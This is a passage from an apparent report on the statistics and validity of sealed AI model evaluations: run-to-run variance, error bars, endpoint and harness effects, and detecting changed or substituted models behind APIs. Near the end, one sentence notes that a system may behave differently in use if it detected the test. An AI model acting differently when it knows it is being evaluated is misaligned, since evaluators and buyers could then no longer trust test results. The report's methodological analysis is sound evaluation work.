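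An evaluator with its own copy of the weights can remove this variation. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the method for SGLang, a program for running language models. An evaluator that uses a developer's endpoint can't do this, because the developer controls the software.

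Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score itself. In one example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer. That answer is correct on the three quarters of questions where its chance was above one half and wrong on the rest, so it scores 75%. The score no longer varies between runs, but it is 8 points too high for anyone who uses the model at its normal temperature.

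In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two harnesses and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved an average of 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same harness. Temperature 0 did not make any model's scores steadier from run to run.

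### Why agents can vary more

In SWE-bench Verified, models work as agents, taking many steps and using tools such as a code editor, and each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to try different solutions. For example, one run might open the faulty file first, while another starts with a different file and spends an hour changing code that has no bug.

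*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports an extreme case. On one task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Results varied most on complex tasks involving several applications and least on simple tasks within one application. This fits the idea that each decision is another chance for two runs to diverge.

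Scores on long tasks don't always vary between runs, though. A third model scored 0.10 on all three runs of the same task, presumably because it lacked some necessary skill. An agent that checks its own work may also recover from a poor start.

Results on single tasks can vary a lot between runs even when the total score hardly changes. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development, the same model attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, they would mostly cancel out, and the total score would typically move by only about 1 percentage point. But the tasks came from 50 software projects, and on one of these the model's score fell from 30% to 0%. A single run could therefore be very misleading about the model's performance on that project.

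### Separating the two kinds of chance

Suppose a model takes the same 200-item test repeatedly. It always gets 116 items right and 36 wrong, and it has an even chance of getting each of the other 48 right on any run. It will average 116 + 24 = 140 correct answers, or 70%.

If the evaluator reruns the same test, only those 48 items can change. The number of heads in 48 coin tosses typically differs from 24 by √(48 × ¼), or about 3.5, which is 1.7 points of the score. But the evaluator could also have picked a different 200 items, with more or fewer of the ones this model finds hard. To include that source of error, let xᵢ be the model's chance of getting item i right. Its result on a single attempt is

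result = xᵢ + random error

The random error averages zero on every item, so it is unrelated to xᵢ and the variances of the two parts simply add. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The variance of xᵢ across items is the between-item variance:

(116 × 0.3² + 36 × 0.7² + 48 × 0.2²) / 200 = 0.15

The numbers 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 are the distances of 100%, 0% and 50% from the average of 70%. The average variance of the random error is the within-item variance. For an item with chance x it equals x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0 for an item that always goes the same way:

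(48 × 0.25) / 200 = 0.06

Averaging k separate answers to each item divides the within-item variance by k but leaves the between-item variance alone. Averaging over N independently chosen items divides both by N. This gives Miller's formula:

variance of the score = (between-item variance + within-item variance / k) / N

The standard error is the square root of this. With 200 items and one answer each, it is √((0.15 + 0.06) / 200), or 3.2 points. The between-item variance does not contribute when the same items are rerun, so the standard error is then √(0.06 / 200), or 1.7 points, as in the coin-toss calculation.

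| Design | Answers needed | Standard error for new items | Standard error for the same items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 answer each | 200 | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 items, 5 answers each | 1,000 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 200 items, 20 answers each | 4,000 | 2.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

Repeats and extra items therefore fix different problems. Rerunning the same items can show whether an endpoint has changed since a test, and collecting five answers per item makes that comparison much more sensitive. But repeats do little to help a buyer predict how the model will do on new work. With one answer per item, the 95% interval for new items runs from about 64% to 76%, and even unlimited repeats would narrow it only to 65% to 75%.

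An analyst can easily hide this by treating 1,000 answers to 200 items as answers to 1,000 different items. The standard error would then appear to be 1.4 points when it is really 2.8. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each item first and then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

Repeating each item helps more when the model's results vary more between attempts. In another of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which makes the within-item variance twice the between-item variance. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half. The 200-item example is probably closer to a typical agent test. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured a between-item variance of 0.143 and a within-item variance of 0.040 when one model repeated 87 tasks.

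The formula also assumes that the evaluator chose each item independently. If a test has ten questions about each of 20 documents, a model that misunderstands one document may get all ten questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this on DROP, a reading test in which many questions share a passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The formula would also understate the error on a sealed test made up of many variations on a few ideas.

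### Comparing two models on the same items

If two models took the same test, the standard errors of their separate scores overstate the uncertainty about which is better, because unusually easy items raise both scores. An analyst can correct for this with a paired comparison, which involves subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item and calculating the standard error of the average difference.

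Suppose two models each have the variances in the 200-item example, and their chances of success have a correlation of 0.7 across items. The variance of the difference is then

(0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.06/k + 0.06/k) / 200

An unpaired comparison leaves out the term that is subtracted.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
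| Unpaired, 1 answer per item | 4.6 points | 9.0 points |
| Unpaired, 5 answers per item | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |
| Paired, 1 answer per item | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Paired, 5 answers per item | 2.4 points | 4.7 points |

Pairing requires no extra testing, since the models have already answered the questions. It also makes repeats more useful because it removes much of the between-item variance, leaving the random variation in each model's answers as a larger share of what remains. But pairing requires each model's results on individual items, which a published table of total scores doesn't include.

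Even a paired comparison on 200 items will miss many real differences. With one answer per item, one model must truly be about 9 points better for the test to have an 80% chance of showing a significant lead. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with the same probability would take about 1,000 questions, assuming no random variation in the answers. A sealed test with a few hundred items can usually separate a strong model from a mediocre one, but it often can't show which of the two leading models is better.

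### Error bars for small tests

Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution. The 95% interval is then the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method works badly on small tests. If a model gets all 20 items right, its estimated standard error is zero and the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 20 questions are too few to be certain that the model is perfect.

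Three other methods avoid this. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, uses the probability of each possible number of correct answers instead of a bell curve. The Wilson interval still uses a bell curve, but calculates the standard error from each candidate true accuracy instead of the observed score. A Bayesian interval starts with an assumption about how likely each accuracy is, normally that all are equally likely, and updates it with the results.

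| Result on 20 items | Normal formula | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 right | 77% to 103% | 68% to 99% | 70% to 97% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 right | 100% to 100% | 83% to 100% | 84% to 100% | 84% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained that accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact interval is usually wider than it needs to be. For a safety test, some evaluators might reasonably prefer the exact interval's extra caution.

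The method matters much less for the score of 70% on 200 items. The normal formula gives 64% to 76% and Wilson's gives 63% to 76%. But many tests report separate scores for subjects or difficulty levels, and each may rest on only 20 items. The simple versions of these intervals also assume one answer per item. Bowyer and colleagues favour Bayesian methods for repeated or related items because they are easier to extend and because the usual correction for related items also failed in their small simulated tests.

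### How much do real scores and rankings move?

In the 60,000 attempts by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and settings. A typical run would be off by somewhat less, because the highest and lowest of ten results normally lie about three standard deviations apart. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. With one harness, the model Devstral 2 had a standard deviation of 1.1 points on 500 tasks, which implies a within-item variance of about 0.06, as in the worked example.

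Small improvements are therefore hard to confirm. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of repeated runs of coding agents, cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Both figures apply to those particular 500 tasks, and an agent could have a well-established 1-point lead on them but no lead on other software.

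A few unstable items can cause most of the variation. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points on a 100-point scale. The study chose a mid-range model likely to be unsteady, so a stronger or weaker model might have fewer mixed results.

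Models also differ in how consistently they perform on the same tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* had several models repeat 50 tasks, and results varied on 18% of the tasks for one model and 46% for another. When a model had originally passed a task and its results varied, the repeats scored lower on average, while repeats of tasks it had originally failed tended to score higher. The average over all the tasks barely changed. An auditor who reran only a model's successes would therefore see its score fall even if the model hadn't changed, because some of those successes were lucky.

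*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, shows how chance variation between runs affects a ranking. Eight agents attempted every task three times, and the paper's table gives a separate score for each round.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-Preview | 34.6% | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27.9% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.5% | 26.0% | 24.9% |
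| GLM-5.3-Flash | 25.4% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.2% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.5% | 19.8% | 21.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 19.3% | 19.9% | 14.2% |
| Hy3 | 11.2% | 12.1% | 12.2% |

The top two agents and the last one kept their places in every round. Grok 4.6 led GLM-5.3-Flash by nearly 4 points in the second round and trailed it by 4 in the third. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 were within 0.3 points of each other in the first two rounds, and their order changed each time. A single round would have been enough to identify the best and worst agents here, but not to rank the agents in between. All three rounds used the same tasks, so they can't show how the ranking would change with new ones.

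### When every answer has to be right

An average can also hide how likely a model is to fail at least once over many attempts, which matters to users. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of processing each refund correctly, independent of the others. The chance that it processes 100 refunds in a row correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Whether the failures are independent matters a lot. A model could also average 99% by handling 99 kinds of refund perfectly and always failing on one rare kind. A company that never dealt with that kind would see no errors. Telling independent failures from consistent ones takes more than one attempt at each task. Of the 87 tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the model passed 24 at least once in five attempts but only 12 every time.

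Researchers therefore use two other measures besides the average score. The looser one, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the stricter one, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. With one of the harnesses used by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@5 is more useful if someone can easily check five attempts and keep the best one, and pass^5 is more useful if nobody will check the work.

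Google DeepMind built a test around the requirement that every repeat be right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 simple questions about text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variations.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers collected six answers to each question and used them to estimate the chance that four attempts would all be correct. If a model gets five of the six right, for instance, four answers chosen at random will all be correct one time in three.

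The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Under the strict rule, they passed an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families. The weakest model passed 18.6% of families.

If Astra's errors had been spread independently over all its answers, it would have passed about 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of families. It did much better than that, so it must be very reliable on most families and unreliable on a few. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual perception, and that extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

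The results don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded the many easy questions that all five models always got right. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on the final questions in one attempt, below the best models' single-attempt scores. Nobody seems to have asked the raters to answer every question four times.

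Even a strict score depends partly on which items happen to be chosen. With 136 families, a pass rate of 92.4% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that the exam's confidence intervals treat each family as a unit, which is the right way to handle groups of related questions. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions private, but the exam isn't a fully sealed evaluation because the company both runs it and enters its own models.

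### How many answers should a sealed test collect?

Collecting many answers to each item within one sealed sitting reduces the noise without weakening the protection against adaptive reuse. It also reveals nothing extra about the questions, because the developer's endpoint receives the full text with the first attempt. Spreading each item's repeats across the sitting makes sense, so that they don't all run while the server is unusually busy or quiet.

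Extra attempts mainly require more computing. In the draft registry entry, 400 items with three attempts of up to an hour each could take 1,200 hours, so the evaluator would need to run about 17 attempts at once to finish in three days. If the variances were the same as in the 200-item example, the extra attempts would reduce the standard error for new items only from 2.3 points to 2.1. They would help more with comparing models and measuring how often the model solves the same problem every time.

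A standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient number of answers per item when the evaluator can also choose how many items to write:

k = √((within-item variance / between-item variance) × (cost of an item / cost of an answer))

Suppose an item costs $200 to write and check, one answer costs $2, and the variances are 0.06 and 0.15. For a test of a single model, k is √(0.4 × 100), or about six. If 20 models share the cost of the items, each item costs $10 per model. Then k is about 1.4, and most of the money should go on more items. If the stock of sealed items is fixed, repeats are the main way to reduce the noise.

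Current practice on repeat runs varies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the company, an independent tester, combines nine tests into one index. The company collects five answers per item on a 40-item science test, three on coding tests with 66 and 132 items, and one on tests with 1,000 and 3,000 questions. But it runs a set of 91 long office tasks only once, presumably because they are expensive to run, even though that set counts for 15% of the index.

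Official guidance does not fix the number of trials per item. In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to run several, balance the number against their budget and record their choice. Evaluators should also report results with standard errors or intervals and, where possible, calculate in advance how many items they need to detect the differences they care about. The network warns that answers vary even at temperature 0. It mostly leaves agent tests to other guides, but says that many of the document's practices also apply to them.

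It is reasonable not to set a fixed number of answers, because the best number depends on the variances and the costs. But an evaluator can estimate both in a small trial on practice items before the sitting, and then state the number in the registration.

Changing the number of attempts per item during the sitting would be risky. To save money, an evaluator might ask everything twice and collect more answers only where the first two disagreed. Suppose a model gets an item right 90% of the time. It will get both answers right 81% of the time, and the evaluator will record the item as 100%. The answers will disagree only 18% of the time, prompting the extra attempts that reveal the true 90%. The item's recorded score would average about 97%, and the whole test would make the model look more consistent than it is.

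## Does the result apply to the model that people use?

Collecting more answers in a sealed evaluation makes the score more precise, but only for the exact system tested. People who use a model with the same name may get a system that works quite differently.

Several versions of a model's weights can share one name. Customers, or the software they use, choose the reasoning effort (how much reasoning text the model generates before it answers), the maximum length of an answer and the tools available. The harness determines how much information the model keeps from one step to the next. Safety filters may block a request that the model would have answered. A company that runs the model may store its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory.

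Unlike random variation, differences of this kind shift the score in the same direction on every run. Suppose an online service cuts off every answer after 32,000 tokens, and this lowers a model's score by 30 points. If an evaluator asks each question once, the score might be 25%, give or take 3 points. Asking each question 100 times would narrow that uncertainty to 0.3 points, but the score would still be about 30 points lower than it would be without the cutoff. The evaluator could find the problem by running the test on other services.

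### The same weights from different companies

Many companies sell access to the most popular open-weight models, so outsiders can measure how much the choice of company matters. Artificial Analysis does this with its Endpoint Accuracy Index. It runs a model's official weights on its own machines, at the precision and settings the developer recommends, and uses the result as a reference. It then gives each company's endpoint the same three tests.

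Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists three sets of tests: 500 tasks in which the model has to use software tools, repeated 3 times; 250 hard academic questions, repeated 10 times; and 25 questions about very long documents, repeated 25 times. The company expresses an endpoint's score on each set as a percentage of the reference score and averages the three percentages, so an index of 100 means that the endpoint matches the reference. An endpoint counts as below the reference if its whole 95% confidence interval is under 100.

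Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covers 103 endpoints for six models, tested between 8 October and 4 November. Of these, 24 were below the reference. If every endpoint had matched it, only two or three would have fallen below by chance. The choice of company mattered much more for some models than for others. All 22 endpoints for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were in line with the reference, but 10 of the 26 for GLM-5.3 were below it.

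Artificial Analysis traced most of the low scores to how the companies had set up their services.

| What the endpoint did | Model and test | Endpoint's score | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped answers at about 32,000 tokens | GLM-5.3 Flash, academic questions | 22.3% and 28.5% | 55.4% |
| Stopped answers at 16,384 tokens | GLM-5.3, academic questions | 7.6% | 63.6% |
| Let the model fall into repetitive loops | GLM-5.3, academic questions | 19.6% | 63.6% |
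| Produced about 30% less reasoning | GLM-5.3 Flash, academic questions | 48.4% and 48.6% | 55.4% |
| Returned text, such as booking IDs, as numbers | Muse Spark Open, tool use | 49.9% and 50.7% | 59.1% |

The two GLM-5.3 Flash endpoints in the first row cut off about half of the model's answers. If the model got no credit for those, it got roughly 45% to 57% of its finished answers right, which is close to the reference score. The limit therefore probably cut off long answers without making short ones much worse. Artificial Analysis used the highest reasoning effort available, which produces long answers. A customer who asks simple questions at low effort might never reach the limit.

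The overall index can hide a problem like this. If an endpoint scores 22.3% on that test and the reference scores 55.4%, the endpoint has only 40% of the reference's accuracy there, but its index will still be 80 if it matches the reference on the other two tests. A customer with hard scientific questions would get much worse service than that index suggests.

Problems with tool use can also look like a lack of ability. When the index began in August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that some endpoints for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 22% on the tool tasks, compared with 37% for the reference. Endpoints vary in how they read and format a model's instructions to its tools, so a model can choose the right action and still fail the task.

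Lower-precision weights mostly did no measurable harm. The reference for GLM-5.3 Flash uses 8 bits for each weight, which allows 256 values, while some companies use 4 bits, which allow 16. All three endpoints with 4-bit weights were in line with the reference, with indexes from 97.2 to 104.2. So was an endpoint that served Muse Spark Open in 4 bits, and Artificial Analysis says that GLM-5.3 also maintained its performance with 4-bit weights. A small loss could go undetected, however, because the index's confidence intervals average about 4.3 points either side. One endpoint also scored below the reference on two of the tests, although Artificial Analysis saw no cut-off answers or drop in reasoning.

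An evaluator that sends a sealed test to a single endpoint can't easily tell whether a low score comes from the model or from the company running it. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can avoid this problem by running the weights itself. The score will then measure the model under good conditions, and customers will need something like the index to find out whether their own provider comes close to that score.

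### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and must work out the rules and the goal for itself. The score reflects how efficiently it solves the games compared with people. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% with the standard one.

The standard and adapted harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and, when the conversation gets long, replaces earlier material with a summary (compaction).

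OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

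The size of the effect also depends on other settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the model that OpenAI released in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter added 60 points at medium effort and 36 at maximum effort. Extra effort helped a lot with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to work things out repeatedly, but hardly mattered with the adapter. So an evaluator can't measure the effect of a harness once and apply the same correction to every score.

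The 100% figure is more relevant to a company that will use GPT-6.2 Astra through OpenAI's own interface, with reasoning kept and compaction turned on. If the company's software discards the model's reasoning after each step, 70.3% is probably the better guide. Both figures measure the model together with a harness, because a model can't play a game without one.

The choice is harder when the goal is to compare models. ARC Prize defended its original rule by saying that one standardised approach without provider-specific settings makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI replies, in effect, that customers don't use its models that way. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but its argument is good because a harness that is the same for everyone may still suit some models better than others.

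The choice between the standard harness and an adapter can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, Astra leads with 100% using an adapter, and Fable 5.2 has 97.7%, evidently also with an adapter. The standard harness is better for comparing models with the same basic equipment, while adapters are better for comparing the complete systems that companies offer.

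ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with clear labels. This seems the best solution, as long as people who repeat the scores keep the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement but leaves much more room for progress.

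Organisers of a sealed test could run both harnesses in the same sitting. They would have to freeze a developer's adapter as part of the submission, because it gives the developer back some of the control that an independent harness is meant to remove, and check that it contains nothing written to help with that type of test.

Tests of dangerous abilities are usually meant to show what a determined person could get the model to do, so the evaluator should use the strongest realistic setup. In its advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. A score from such a test is a lower bound on what the model can do, even if the evaluator kept the questions secret.

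### Differences that come from the evaluator

An evaluator can also change a score by accident. In the 2024 joint exercise by the US, UK and Singapore institutes, debugging raised Singapore's GSM8K score for Llama-3.1 405B from 89.9% to 96.2%. That correction was about ten times the standard errors that the UK and US reported, which were 0.5 to 0.6 points. Repeating the test more times would have reduced Singapore's standard error without correcting the score.

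The institutes also disagreed on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text doesn't answer, and debugging could not have removed the cause. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes scored answers by combining how much of the model's answer was right with how much of the right answer it covered.

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| US | Detailed; asked for step-by-step reasoning; no examples | 82.7 |
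| Singapore | Basic; no step-by-step reasoning; four examples | 77.5 |
| UK | Basic; no step-by-step reasoning; no examples | 73.3 |

The US team had spent extra time improving its instructions for this test. None of the three scores is a mistake. The US figure is closer to what a careful engineer could achieve, and the UK figure is closer to what someone would get by typing in a plain request. But a reader who saw only one of them would not know that another competent institute had got a result 9 points higher or lower.

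Evaluators who test agents also have to build the things the agents act on. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe a later project by the same network in which agents used simulated tools in nine languages. In some existing tests, a language model improvised each tool's response, so the same action could produce different results. The participants wrote fixed tools instead, which removed one source of chance but made every result depend on the particular tools they had written.

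Having two teams build separate harnesses for the same sealed questions would reveal many of these differences, but it would also double the number of people who know the questions. A simpler precaution is for a second team to try the harness on public questions first and compare the scores with those it gets from its own setup. This would probably have caught Singapore's problem.

### When the tested model isn't the released one

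In April 2025, Meta announced its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick with a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which would have put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but it was easy to miss. The site's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. They then added the released version, which ranked far lower.

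Voters on the site were judging a model that nobody could download. This would have been a problem even if Meta had entered only one model, instead of first trying 27 private versions there.

Sealing would not have prevented this either. Meta could have frozen the chat version, sent it to an independent evaluator and had it answer secret questions once. The score would have been valid for the chat version, but not for the model that people use. Organisers can prevent this by accepting only models that the public can already use, or by withholding the score until the same model is publicly available. For open-weight models, they can check this exactly, because the released files should have the same hash as the submitted ones.

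### Detecting a changed model from outside

Outsiders can't compare the files of a closed model. They can send questions to the endpoint and look for changes in the answers, but the answers vary randomly even when the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test of whether the model's parameters are the same on two occasions. Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Asking more questions can make both errors less likely, but it costs more.

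One cheap way to detect changes in a model is to track the probabilities that some endpoints report for the tokens they produce, which reveal small changes that wouldn't be visible in the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a study in which researchers requested a single token every hour from each of 189 endpoints, run by 10 companies, for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and flagged an endpoint only if the shift was large both in absolute terms and compared with that endpoint's usual variation.

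Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many other changes the method missed. A change may also be an improvement, such as a fix for a fault.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. This fits the findings of the Endpoint Accuracy Index, because a company can change many things about a service while the model's weights stay the same. These counts don't show that closed models are more stable, because the comparison also depends on how many closed models the researchers tracked.

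Substitution is when a company sells access to one model but answers some or all requests with another, which may be cheaper to run. It is hard to detect if the company replaces only a small share of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested a method for this on models from the Qwen and Gemma families, using two sets of prompts for each. With 200 queries, it had these chances of detecting an endpoint that answered 10% of requests with its main substitute model:

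| Model family | First set of prompts | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 33% | 69% |
| Gemma | 89% | 100% |

The highest false-alarm rate for any unaltered endpoint was between 0.2% and 6.9%, depending on the model family and prompts. These rates are low enough for deciding which endpoints to investigate, but not for accusing a company of cheating. Suppose 5 endpoints in 100 substitute models, and a test catches a third of them and wrongly flags 3.5% of the rest. It will raise about five alarms on average, and about two thirds of them will be false. Repeating the test on flagged endpoints would remove many of the false alarms, unless a harmless quirk of an endpoint triggers the test every time.

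These methods also require data on how the genuine model behaves. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint and covers 16 commercial endpoints. It collects the genuine model's fingerprint through a routing service, with the provider fixed and automatic switching turned off. This works well for finding a reseller that supplies a cheaper model, but less well if the suspect is the developer, because the only available fingerprint of a closed model comes from the developer's own endpoint. If a developer used a stronger model for both the sealed test and the fingerprint, later checks could reveal the switch back. If it used the stronger model only for the sealed test, the fingerprint would match what customers get, and the checks would miss the substitution.

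Evaluators can reduce this risk by mixing the fingerprint questions with the test questions during the sealed sitting. They can then repeat the fingerprint questions from an ordinary customer account that the developer can't link to them.

### What freezing can secure

If the organisers hold a frozen copy of the weights, they can be almost certain which model they tested. For a closed model, they usually have to rely on the developer's promise that it was frozen, unless attestation in an enclave confirms which software ran. None of these arrangements stops the developer from changing the safety filters after the test, lowering the default reasoning effort or pointing the same model name at a newer version.

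People who use a chatbot's website or phone app may be using a system that differs even more from the one tested. The app may add its own instructions, search the web, or send easy questions to a smaller model. To make a claim about the app, an evaluator has to test the app itself, which is harder to freeze because its developer may change parts of it at any time. Even a system with the same configuration as the tested one may behave differently in use if it detected the test.

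To check whether a closed model has changed, the evaluator can ask a separate set of control questions during the sealed sitting and again every month or so. Rerunning the sealed questions would be the most direct check, but each rerun gives the developer another chance to log them. With 1,000 control questions, one answer to each and the within-item variance of 0.06 used earlier, the evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change.

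A steady average score on the control questions is only partly reassuring, because the developer might have improved the model's mathematics and weakened its medical advice, leaving the average unchanged. The control questions therefore need to resemble the sealed ones, and the evaluator should look at results by subject as well as the average.

### When should a result expire?

Artificial Analysis calls its endpoint results snapshots and dates each one, because companies keep updating their services. Sealed results for closed models need dates for the same reason. In the log-probability study, 29 of the 189 endpoints (15%) showed a suspected change in a little over four months. At that pace, up to about 40% would show one within a year, so checking the control questions monthly makes more sense than waiting for an annual retest.

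A result for a closed model should lapse when the developer withdraws the version or announces a change to it, or when answers to the control questions shift in a way the evaluator can't explain. If nobody is checking for changes, a fixed expiry date a few months after the test would be a reasonable substitute. Once a result lapses, the score is still a correct record of how the model did on the test date, but buyers should stop using it as evidence about the current service.

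Some results will be out of date almost as soon as they appear. ARC Prize lists new numbered releases from OpenAI on 9 July, 2 September, 29 September and 17 November 2026, about six weeks apart on average. In the timetable that Cruz and Aji suggest for their Olympiad, the call for submissions and the evaluation together take five to eight weeks, so a developer that froze its model early in that period might well have replaced it before the results came out. A buyer could usually still treat the old version's score as some evidence about the new one, since developers try not to make their models worse, but the new version may also have different filters and default settings.

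Results for open-weight models stay valid for longer. A hospital that runs the same weights with the same harness and settings as the evaluator can rely on the score for years, as long as its work doesn't change. But an evaluator that improves its harness can no longer compare new scores with old ones. OpenAI gives the example of METR, a non-profit that estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new setup.

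Evidence that a model can do something dangerous stays valid for as long as people can use that model, but evidence that it can't may become outdated even if nobody changes the weights, because someone may find a better way to use the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings. If a safety decision had depended on the model being bad at such games, the evaluator would have needed to reconsider it immediately.

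## Who can check a test that nobody may see?

When a developer reports a score on a public benchmark, outsiders can read the questions, check the answer key and repeat the test. They can do none of this with a sealed test, so they have to trust that the questions were sensible, the answer key was right and the evaluator had no reason to favour one model. The main objection to sealed tests is therefore that readers must trust the evaluator instead of the developer, and need no less trust than before.

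### Firms that sell training data and also rank models

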